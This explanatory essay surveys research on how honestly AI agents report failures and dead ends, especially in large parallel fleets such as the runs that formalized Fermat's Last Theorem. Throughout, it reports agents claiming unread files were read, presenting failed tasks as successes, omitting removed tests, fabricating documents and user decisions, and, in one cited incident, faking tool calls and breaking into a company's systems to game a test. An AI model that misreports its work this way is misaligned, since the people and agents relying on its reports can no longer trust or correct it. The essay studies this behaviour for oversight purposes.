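# Honest reporting of dead ends and failures by AI agents working in large parallel fleets

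## What an agent fleet is and what its reports are for

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line or a file editor. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. A fleet is a large number of agents, often copies of one model, working in parallel on one problem. Usually one agent, the lead, divides the work among the others, the helpers, and collects their results. Every agent leaves a transcript, the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. In a large fleet almost nobody reads the transcripts, so the lead, the other agents and the people responsible rely on reports, the short accounts each agent writes of what it did and found.

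Fleets became a working method of research in the summer of 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts two cases from mathematics. In August, Anthropic described how its model Claude had coordinated about sixty agents on a partial result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, writing on the order of 100 billion words. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience, review has become the bottleneck, and they estimate that they would need months to review the output of the smaller swarms they ran themselves.

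### A thousand agents on one theorem

The best-documented large fleet worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, formalized the proof in 28.7 hours.

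Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access, and its own branch in Git, which programmers use to keep and merge versions of files. The team received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that an earlier run had already proved. When a helper had a proof, it submitted the file to the shared main branch, where a grader checked it. A grader can be any program, model or person that scores an attempt. For everything else, the agents shared a Postgres database that served as the fleet's common memory, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

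The instructions were minimal. The lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The lead also received nineteen automatic messages, each giving the time remaining and encouraging it to keep going.

According to Martin and colleagues' figures, the team wrote roughly two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than eleven years to read them all. A classifier did check each command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed each action, but these were safety controls. To find out the state of the proof, an agent had to rely on the repository and on what other agents had written in the database.

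Agents on an earlier project had failed after losing that knowledge. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes the first complete formalization of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote over eleven days in August. In several earlier attempts, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which statements depended on which, and duplicated work. The effort succeeded after a move to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it rests on. Any agent could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on.

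The November team managed with an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me, but its agents also ran on a newer model, had individual machines and started with 47 proved lemmas. Nobody can tell from the two runs how much the free-form notes contributed, or whether such notes are enough. The failed attempts are better evidence for the narrower point that agents able to prove things can still fail as a group when they don't know what the group has done.

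### What a report may have to convey

In Lean formalization, a false claim to have finished a proof is unusually easy to catch, because the claimed proof will soon fail the proof checker. But the checker only tests finished proofs, so it offers little help with the other things a fleet needs reported, which include dead ends, uncertainty and overlap with other agents' work.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* contains examples of all four. It is a log of the August run, with verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and written updates. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they show what good and bad reports look like, but not how common either was.

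A reported success is easy to check. On the tenth day, an agent reported that the platform had accepted its 7,300-line proof of a theorem on the first try, and anyone could look that up.

A dead end is a route that somebody tried and that did not work under stated conditions. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about denominators. The second agent checked, agreed and gave up its planned route, commenting that the statement was "maybe still true but not by our method". That qualification is most of the report's value, because without it the next reader may well give up on the statement too.

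Uncertainty includes doubt about whether something is true and about how hard a task will be. One agent had labelled a lemma as a matter of days, but another checked the estimate and saw that the proof idea needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project rated at months. Agents also overestimated difficulty. A step labelled "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. If a lead assigns helpers by such labels, it needs the labels to be calibrated. This means that stated confidence matches how often claims are true, so about 70% of the claims an agent makes at 70% confidence should prove true.

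By Claude's own assessment after the run, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files were exact copies of statements in other proof files. Agents had redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. Part of this duplication comes from the design, since agents proved each statement in isolation to avoid interfering with one another, but agents also can't reuse lemmas they don't know about.

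### From the transcript to the reader

At 2:31 a.m. on the ninth day of the August run, an agent was working on a lemma about a finite group acting on an annulus, a ring-shaped region. It was trying to show that the number of elements in the group divides the degree of a function that the group leaves unchanged. Comparing the function with its transformed copy gave zero. Using a fixed point of the group gave a trivial identity, and a winding-number argument gave no information.

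Then the agent found a better argument. The function minus a suitable constant has m zeros on a certain circle. In this case the group shuffles these zeros in sets of n and leaves none in place, so n must divide m. The agent checked that this still works when zeros are repeated. But the argument requires an exact count of the zeros, including repetitions, and the project had so far proved only that their number is finite. The agent wrote "Too heavy too" and went back to its original plan, which used averaging.

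The transcript contains all of this. In a fleet organised like the November one, where helpers answer to a lead, the helper might tell the lead, "Zero-counting blocked, continuing with averaging." That message leaves out the failed ideas, which hardly matter, and, more seriously, the missing theorem. The lead might then write in the shared store, "Lemma in progress; zero-counting does not work." This note is false, because zero-counting would work as soon as someone proved the counting theorem. A helper who proved it the next day for another purpose would have no reason to come back to the lemma. The person in charge, reading a summary of the store, would see one open lemma among thousands.

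Nobody in this chain lied, and each had good reason to be brief, but they cut the one detail that could have changed what a later reader did. "Needs a zero count with multiplicity; we only have finiteness" would have fitted in the same space.

At the end of the real run, Anthropic made a larger cut by publishing the proof without comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. This also removed anything the notes said about abandoned routes.

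### Honest reports and successful work

Honesty and success are different things, though they are easy to confuse because both look like good performance. An agent succeeds if its work meets the task. It is honest, in the sense that matters here, if its report fits what it did and had reason to think. An agent can therefore fail at a task and report it truthfully, or finish the task and still give a false report.

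At about 10:01 pm on the last evening of the August run, the Prove2Me platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the smaller statements it relies on, and nobody had yet checked the whole structure from end to end. Some agents announced the result without qualification, while one added "modulo re-check". At 10:25 a person on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent explained what the mark did and didn't cover, and suggested "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" as the honest wording.

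The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after, and everything passed. A plain "yes" at 10:25 would therefore have been correct, but it would still have been a bad report, because the agent would have been vouching for a check that nobody had made. The habit matters more than this one answer, because an agent that says "yes" in such cases will also say it when the recheck is going to fail.

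Failed attempts can be valuable when a usable record of them survives. According to Anthropic, about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the unsuccessful attempts before the August run.

### Overclaim, omission and false success

Three terms for bad reports need fixed meanings.

An *overclaim* is a report in which an agent claims to have done or finished work, but its own transcript contradicts the claim. For example, a helper writes that it rebuilt the project after its last edit and saw no errors, but its transcript shows no build after that edit.

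An *omission* is a report that doesn't mention unfinished or failed work, but doesn't explicitly claim that it was done. For example, the lead assigns five lemmas, and the helper describes only its proofs of three. Every sentence in the report is true, but a hurried lead will think the job is finished.

A *false success* is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the files, databases or tests shows that it is not. For example, a helper reports that its proof is in the main branch, but the merge did not complete and that branch still has a gap where the proof should be.

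Overclaims and false successes often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the helper that skipped the build wrote correct code, it overclaimed even though the task is complete. If a faulty tool prints "merged" without merging anything and a helper passes this on, its report will match its transcript but still be a false success. An auditor would find the skipped build only in the transcript and the failed merge only in the final files.

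None of these definitions refers to intent. To apply them, one compares a text with a record or with the state of the world, which anyone can do without deciding what a language model means or believes. There are also many innocent ways to get a report wrong. An hour and a half before the August run finished, an agent rechecked a lemma it had ticked as true when reviewing it, and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. It wrote, "Own-miss. I must post a correction promptly." Outdated information can also make a report wrong, sometimes by making it too pessimistic. Minutes after the final theorem closed, another agent was still working from an earlier reading in which the last step was open.

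The length of a task is another cause of false reports. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a coding model that uses compaction, which condenses its earlier work so that it can continue past the limit of what it can process at once. If the condensed version omits a failed test, the final report probably will too. Some false reports may well be deliberate, and calling a report an overclaim leaves open whether it was.

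### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies treat honesty as a central value in the documents they publish on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and says Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out saying that a failed or half-done task is finished, or arranging true statements so that the reader thinks it is. The word "anyone" matters in a fleet because most of a helper's readers are other agents.

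OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of 29 October 2026 arranges its guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". This covers the model's reports of its work and its doubts as well as its statements of fact.

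An older version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave more practical detail. An assistant that could not complete a task within the agreed limits had to tell the user and ask for approval to widen them. It also had to document its actions clearly, and any agents it delegated work to had to keep to the same limits. OpenAI has since replaced that text, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version and its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar", so the duties probably survive in substance even if the wording has changed.

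A ban on deceiving people covers only some of the errors described above. The reviewer that cancelled on the wrong side deceived nobody, and neither did the imagined lead whose note dismissed zero-counting. Requiring an agent to be truthful about what it does and what it is uncertain about is more demanding, because the agent has to go back and check before it can meet that standard.

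## How often agents overstate what they did

Since late 2025, several research groups have compared agents' reports with what the agents did. The rates of misleading reports ranged from about 2% to about 80%, mostly because the groups counted different things. All of the groups studied agents working alone or with a few helpers of their own, so none of the rates are for large fleets.

### Claims to have read every file

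A claim to have read a file is easy to check, because reading a file leaves its text in the transcript. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this fact to build a test called OverclaimBench, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Each agent received a folder of files and had to write a one-page brief about them. The five scenarios were a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files).

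The tasks were tedious but feasible. The researchers didn't break tools, hide files or encourage the agents to lie. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Each folder fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model, so those agents had room for the files they skipped. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

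To check a run, Smyth and colleagues use a program that involves no model judgment. It lists every line that occurs in only one file of the folder, and counts a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in the output of the agent's tools. One such line in a search result is enough, but a filename in a directory listing is not. Lines read by a helper count for the agent that sent the helper. If any files remain untouched, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compares the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of touched and untouched files. The judge decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed a complete review.

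Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted the gap in 152 of these, left it unmentioned in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if it contains an omission or an overclaim. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs were misleading.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had seen text from only 136 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. In a short, honest report from another run, Claude Opus 5 counted the 74 proofs it had read line by line, explained what it had checked in the others,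 and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

OverclaimBench counts a review as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it did not see every line. Only 19.3% of runs displayed every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, touched all 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all, but it saw only 57% of the lines. Under a stricter rule, more runs would count as incomplete and probably more as overclaims.

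The judge leaves more room for error. Smyth and colleagues applied it eight times to each of the 774 incomplete runs, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreement was over whether a run had overclaimed or only omitted something, which doesn't affect the combined figure. The judge is therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

The choice of tasks raises the rates. The team made the folders large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The 80.4% rate therefore applies to long, dull reviews, and agents may well report more faithfully on other work. But many people would like to use fleets for such reviews.

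Each folder also contained one to four planted defects, such as full payment-card numbers in a billing service's records, or a backup job that reported success while failing. Overclaiming runs missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 42.0% for runs with an omission and 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool output and 1.8% when it hadn't, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. But it keeps readers from knowing that the review has probably missed something. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot, but their readers knew that files remained unread.

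### Claims to have finished the task

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes using two benchmarks that record how each task really ended. Tau2-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and a program compares the final database with what the task required. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and music, and automatic tests check what changed.

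Eight model families produced 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), the agent claimed to have done the job, for example by saying it had processed a refund that wasn't in the database. In 753, it acknowledged the problem, passed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

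The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was much lower in telecom (3%) than in the airline and shop settings (45% or more). The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can independently check the system's state, and Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. Only one setting allows this check, and it has 15 cases, so the difference could easily have another cause.

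AppWorld's results need less interpretation, because agents report the outcome by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry, the agent wrote "success". This figure comes from models of the GPT-4o era, and it excludes runs that ended without an entry and agent designs that write "success" regardless of the outcome. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. Agents that falsely claimed success on easy tasks had usually stopped early, after an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

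Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that could not be completed as the user had asked. Each task had one of five obstacles. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file, but the tool for reading files was broken, the file lacked the needed information, or the file was unreadable and another with a similar name was next to it. In the other tasks, the agent had to download and save a document, usually before analysing it, but it had no download tool or the document did not exist. An agent counted as honest if it reported the problem or disclosed where its answer really came from.

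When the reading tool was broken, the models failed to report it in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file lacked the information, they failed to report that in 76.4% of tasks on average. In 53.6% of the tasks with a similarly named file nearby, the agent took its answer from that file without saying so. When the requested document did not exist, agents in 45.0% of tasks wrote a fake one and saved it with no indication that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote fake documents too, but it always labelled them, so its rate was zero. It did no better than average when the reading tool was broken.

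Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. Helpers may also leave failures unreported if the lead agent gives them a form with no field for failure.

When Guo and colleagues also told the three models not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal, the rate of unreported failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. They call these reductions limited, which slightly understates them, since the instruction removed between 40% and 61% of the unreported failures. Still, a lead would be badly informed if a quarter to a half of such failures went unreported. In the conference version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu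 and colleagues (2026) added a tool for reporting failure. It cut the rate from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

### Reports from ordinary work

Three groups used SWE-chat to study how agents report their work in ordinary use. SWE-chat is a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. Most of these agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

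Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one work report from each where they could, for a total of 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the transcript contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the transcript established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and more than one in 100 of those. They caution that these figures describe their sample and are not an estimate for the whole collection.

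What do agents get wrong? Yang and colleagues answered this from a separate set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They sorted the claims into four categories, which overlap slightly:

- **Overstated success** (69.3%). One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch.
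- **Misreported observations** (13.3%). An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that there were now fourteen.
- **Faulty explanations** (12.4%). An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording, although its observations did not single that component out.
- **Misattributed evidence** (8.3%). An agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on belonged to the previous version.

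Most of these agents had done real work, and the details of that work made their reports convincing. The shares cover only errors that somebody noticed, so subtle mistakes about causes or sources may be more common in practice than in this set. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

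Zhang (2026) looked for overselling by coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce. She defines overselling as leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the transcript supports. She used 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A model judge applied a long rubric, and a second model argued against every verdict of "severe". A severe case had to be flagrant, such as invented test results, or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false assurance.

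Transluce's judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, the source of the often-quoted 2% figure, and some overselling in 34.7%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 5.7% respectively. Across both sets, about 1% of sessions contained severe overselling. In a typical minor case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The user could check the link by glancing at the screen.

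Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched the claims in each agent's final message to the actions in its log. Across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, the final message referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. This share was almost the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's work.

The one-in-eleven figure is less bad than it sounds, because most of the unmentioned actions were presumably routine. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, but few readers want to hear about every file an agent opened. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a report omits something the reader needs. It compares the instructions that follow from the report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are restored.

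Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims, but their method did poorly when tested. Where simple text matching could not connect a claim to the log, a model decided whether the log supported it. By this method, 35.3% of all claims lacked support. But when a person coded 99 of the model's cases without seeing its answers, the two agreed on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model judged 67% of the sampled claims to be supported, and the person 36%.

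The authors therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure, except that it is probably too low because the model is so lenient. The one-in-eleven figure still holds, since a lenient model can only add matches between claims and actions. Transluce's rates also come from a model judge. Its team revised the rubric after spot checks and comparison with a small hand-labelled set, but the failed test is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

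### Why the rates run from 2% to 80%

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | Reviews with an untouched file | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | False entry of "success" | Failed tasks with an entry | 75.8% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | False success | Failed tasks | 35.6% |
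| Advani, tau2-bench | False success | All tasks | 6.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Unreported failure to read a file | Tasks with a broken reading tool | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Any overselling | Sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |

The choice of denominator affects the rate most. The highest rates count only cases where something had already gone wrong, so they measure how honestly agents report failure. In the tau2-bench data, counting all attempts instead lowers the rate from 35.6% to 6.2%. The higher rate is more relevant to a lead that already knows a helper was stuck, and the lower rate to a lead reading a random report.

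Yang and colleagues and Transluce used the same collection, and most of the gap between their rates comes from how severe a case had to be to count. If Transluce's minor cases are included, its rate comes within three percentage points of theirs. This agreement would mean more if the two groups had counted the same unit. Transluce flagged a session if any message in it oversold the work, even if the agent later corrected itself, whereas Yang and colleagues examined one report per session. One bad claim was enough to put a report among their 37%, and the reports were fairly long. The 409 that they used to test a detector contained 2,356 claims they could settle, nearly six per report. The 35.3% from the failed validation is a share of individual claims, so it doesn't confirm either group's rate.

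The studies also differ in task design. Guo and colleagues made honest success impossible, and Smyth and colleagues chose work that tempts an agent to stop early. The developers in SWE-chat set whatever tasks they had, many of them presumably short, and were there to object. Even in ordinary use, the rate varies a good deal with the setting, from 34.7% in one of Transluce's two sets to 5.7% in the other. Transluce's staff may have chosen different tasks, models or instructions, and the study can't separate the effects of these.

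Fleet work is probably towards the demanding end. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the agents he used frequently oversold their work. He added that this was probably more common and more visible in his case because he often sets difficult tasks that are hard to check and lets agents run for a long time without supervision. Fleets work under the same conditions, so the 2% is a poor guide to what a lead will receive, although nobody has measured the right figure.

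### Whether newer models do better

On some tests, newer models are much more honest about their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's guide to the system card in which Anthropic published its tests of the two models, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 came out between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers it noticeably more honest than its predecessor, especially when working as an agent.

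OverclaimBench also tested Fable 5. The model left files untouched in 53 of its 100 runs, and in 39 of those 53 (73.6%) it claimed a complete review. Its rate on the other test of honest reporting was 4.6%. The two tests use different tasks and denominators, but even across all 100 OverclaimBench runs, Fable 5 overclaimed in 39%. Training that makes a model's code summaries honest evidently doesn't guarantee an honest account of what it read.

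Within each of the two largest families on OverclaimBench, the stronger models produced fewer misleading reports, mainly because they skipped files less often. Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of 100 runs, compared with 62 for the smaller Sonnet 5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-sol did so in 56 and GPT-5.6-luna in 75. When the stronger models did skip files, they were about as likely as the weaker ones to hide it, and Smyth and colleagues found no significant effect of capability on that rate in either family. If this holds generally, better models will give fewer false reports on work they find easy but will keep giving them on work at the limit of their ability, which is where research fleets operate.

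The families also mislead in different ways. Across the three models in each family, Claude models misled in 73% of their incomplete runs and GPT-5.6 models in 93.6%. Yet the Claude models made an explicit false claim more often, in 65% of incomplete runs against 48%, while the GPT models more often did not mention the gap. Readers notice false statements more easily than omissions, which may be why Greenblatt, who mostly used Anthropic's models, had found overselling less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex.

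Anthropic and OpenAI now track this behaviour themselves. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. But a newer model can be less honest than older ones. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Lying on instruction is, however, a different failing from overstating one's own work.

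Figures from everyday use can't settle whether agents are overstating their work less over time. In Transluce's SWE-chat data, overselling occurred in 54.5% of sessions with Sonnet 4.5, 39.6% with Sonnet 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. But different people used these models for different tasks, and only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7, so Transluce calls the comparison unreliable. Yang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of the problems developers raise with coding agents, but this could simply mean that agents have become better at everything else.

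All these measurements are also of older models than the ones now in use. OverclaimBench covers Claude 5 and GPT-5.6, but the fleet that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in November ran on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

### Whether the models know that their reports mislead

Agents sometimes omit or contradict facts they recorded moments earlier. Zhang gives the example of an agent converting a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then wrote the user a summary with a tick next to "Integration Tests Converted" and no mention of the removal. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their logs, where an agent looking for the dose of a drug recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

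Other transcripts suggest that the agent had misled itself first. In a session from Transluce's rubric, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It then saved a list of the "decisions" for other agents to follow. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions". Transluce rated the case severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote. But nothing in the reasoning shows an intent to deceive, and the false belief, if that is the right word, appeared there before it appeared in the report.

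Something similar seems to happen when agents read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a planted error and asked it to sign the proof off. When the model approved the proof, it often restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. Longer reasoning does not fix this. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in Advani's tau2-bench data, tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

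An agent may also report what it planned to do rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each report with the agent's stated plan and its actions. When an agent kept to its plan, the report reflected its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. This could be concealment, but the same pattern would be expected if the agent were summarising from its old plan, and the authors say they can't distinguish the two explanations from their data.

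The effect of instructions is better evidence of what the models can notice. When Guo and colleagues asked for anomalies, two of their three models reported more than half of the failures they would otherwise have left out. The instruction contained no information about the broken tools, so the models must already have been able to detect those failures. GPT-5's labels on its synthetic files also suggest this. In many cases, then, the models could detect the failure but lacked a reason to mention it. This doesn't prove that they knew they were deceiving anyone by leaving it out.

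Reading more agents' reasoning would help, but little of it is available. Only 11.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat include any separate reasoning text, and the passages have a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that they are summaries. For most misleading reports from ordinary work, the transcript can therefore show that the agent had the correct information available, but not how it interpreted that information.

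## Why training can favour claims of success

Many of the agents that gave misleading reports had the correct information in their own transcripts. One likely reason they misreported it is the way developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more common. The score is often an outcome-based reward, which depends on the final result of an attempt and not on its individual steps. If false claims of success score better on average than admissions of failure, the model will make more of them. This can happen without the model reasoning about scores, or even having any sign that a grader exists.

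### When a false claim pays

Suppose that an agent has failed at a task and now has to write its report. A success that the grader accepts earns 1, and an admitted failure earns *a*. A false claim gets past the grader with probability *g*, and if the grader catches it, the agent loses *c*. On average, a false claim then earns *g* − (1 − *g*)*c*, so claiming pays when

*g* − (1 − *g*)*c* > *a*.

In the simplest scheme, every failure scores zero however the agent describes it, so *a* and *c* are both 0. Claiming success after a failure then has a higher expected score than admitting it if the grader ever accepts a false claim. Even with a perfect grader, this scheme doesn't favour honesty, because an admission and a caught lie score the same.

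A common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. For example, ten agents might all fail a task, with five admitting it and five claiming success. If the grader accepts one of the false claims, giving it a score of 1 and every other attempt 0, the average is 0.1. The accepted claim is then 0.9 above average, and the other nine attempts are each 0.1 below. In total, the five claims are 0.5 above average and the five admissions are 0.5 below, so training will push the model towards claiming success even though the grader caught four of the five false claims.

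A penalty *c* for rejected claims can reverse this. With *a* = 0 and *g* = 0.2, a false claim earns 0.2 − 0.8*c* on average, so the penalty must exceed 0.25 to deter it. In general, the penalty must exceed (*g* − *a*)/(1 − *g*), which rises steeply as the grader accepts more false claims. With *a* = 0, this threshold is 1 when the grader accepts half of all false claims and 9 when it accepts nine in ten. Penalties that large also hurt agents that truthfully report success, because graders sometimes reject good work. If the grader wrongly rejects one true success in ten and the penalty is 9, these agents earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average.

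The developer could instead raise *a*, but then agents may give up too early. Let *p* be the chance that further work would succeed. If the agent must either admit failure now or make one more attempt and get no reward if it fails, it does better by stopping whenever *a* exceeds *p*. With *a* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.2, it would give up a one-in-five chance of solving the problem.

The danger is smaller if the agent can still admit failure after trying again. Further work then earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* on average, which is never less than *a*. Stopping gives a higher reward only if further work carries a penalty, *k*, greater than *p*(1 − *a*). Raising *a* lowers this threshold, so more credit for admitting failure still makes an agent stop sooner.

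On hard problems, credit alone may not work. In the all-or-nothing case, *a* has to be at least *g* to deter false claims and at most *p* to keep the agent working. If the chance of success (*p*) is 5% and a false claim gets through 20% of the time (*g*), no value of *a* does both. Adding a penalty above 0.25 for false claims that are caught would deter them even if *a* were zero. Research fleets work on problems where *p* is low and checking is difficult, so they are likely to face this conflict often.

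### What the grader can see

The value of *g* depends on what evidence the grader sees. A well-written report won't help an agent whose code fails a hidden test. But a grader that reads only the final report can judge only whether the work sounds finished, and an agent can make it sound more finished without doing any more of it.

Smyth and colleagues note that a grader may inspect a full transcript and still give one score for the whole attempt. A false sentence in an otherwise good attempt then earns the same reward as the rest. Agents can also fake their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of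 faked tool calls.

Human raters are also biased towards confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), whom Smyth and colleagues cite, found that an assertive tone could make answers seem more factual without making them so. If a rater prefers a false report of "All five lemmas proved" to an honest one of "Three proved, two failed, reasons attached", training favours the false report, although nobody meant to reward dishonesty. In the inequality, the rater's preference raises *g* and lowers *a*.

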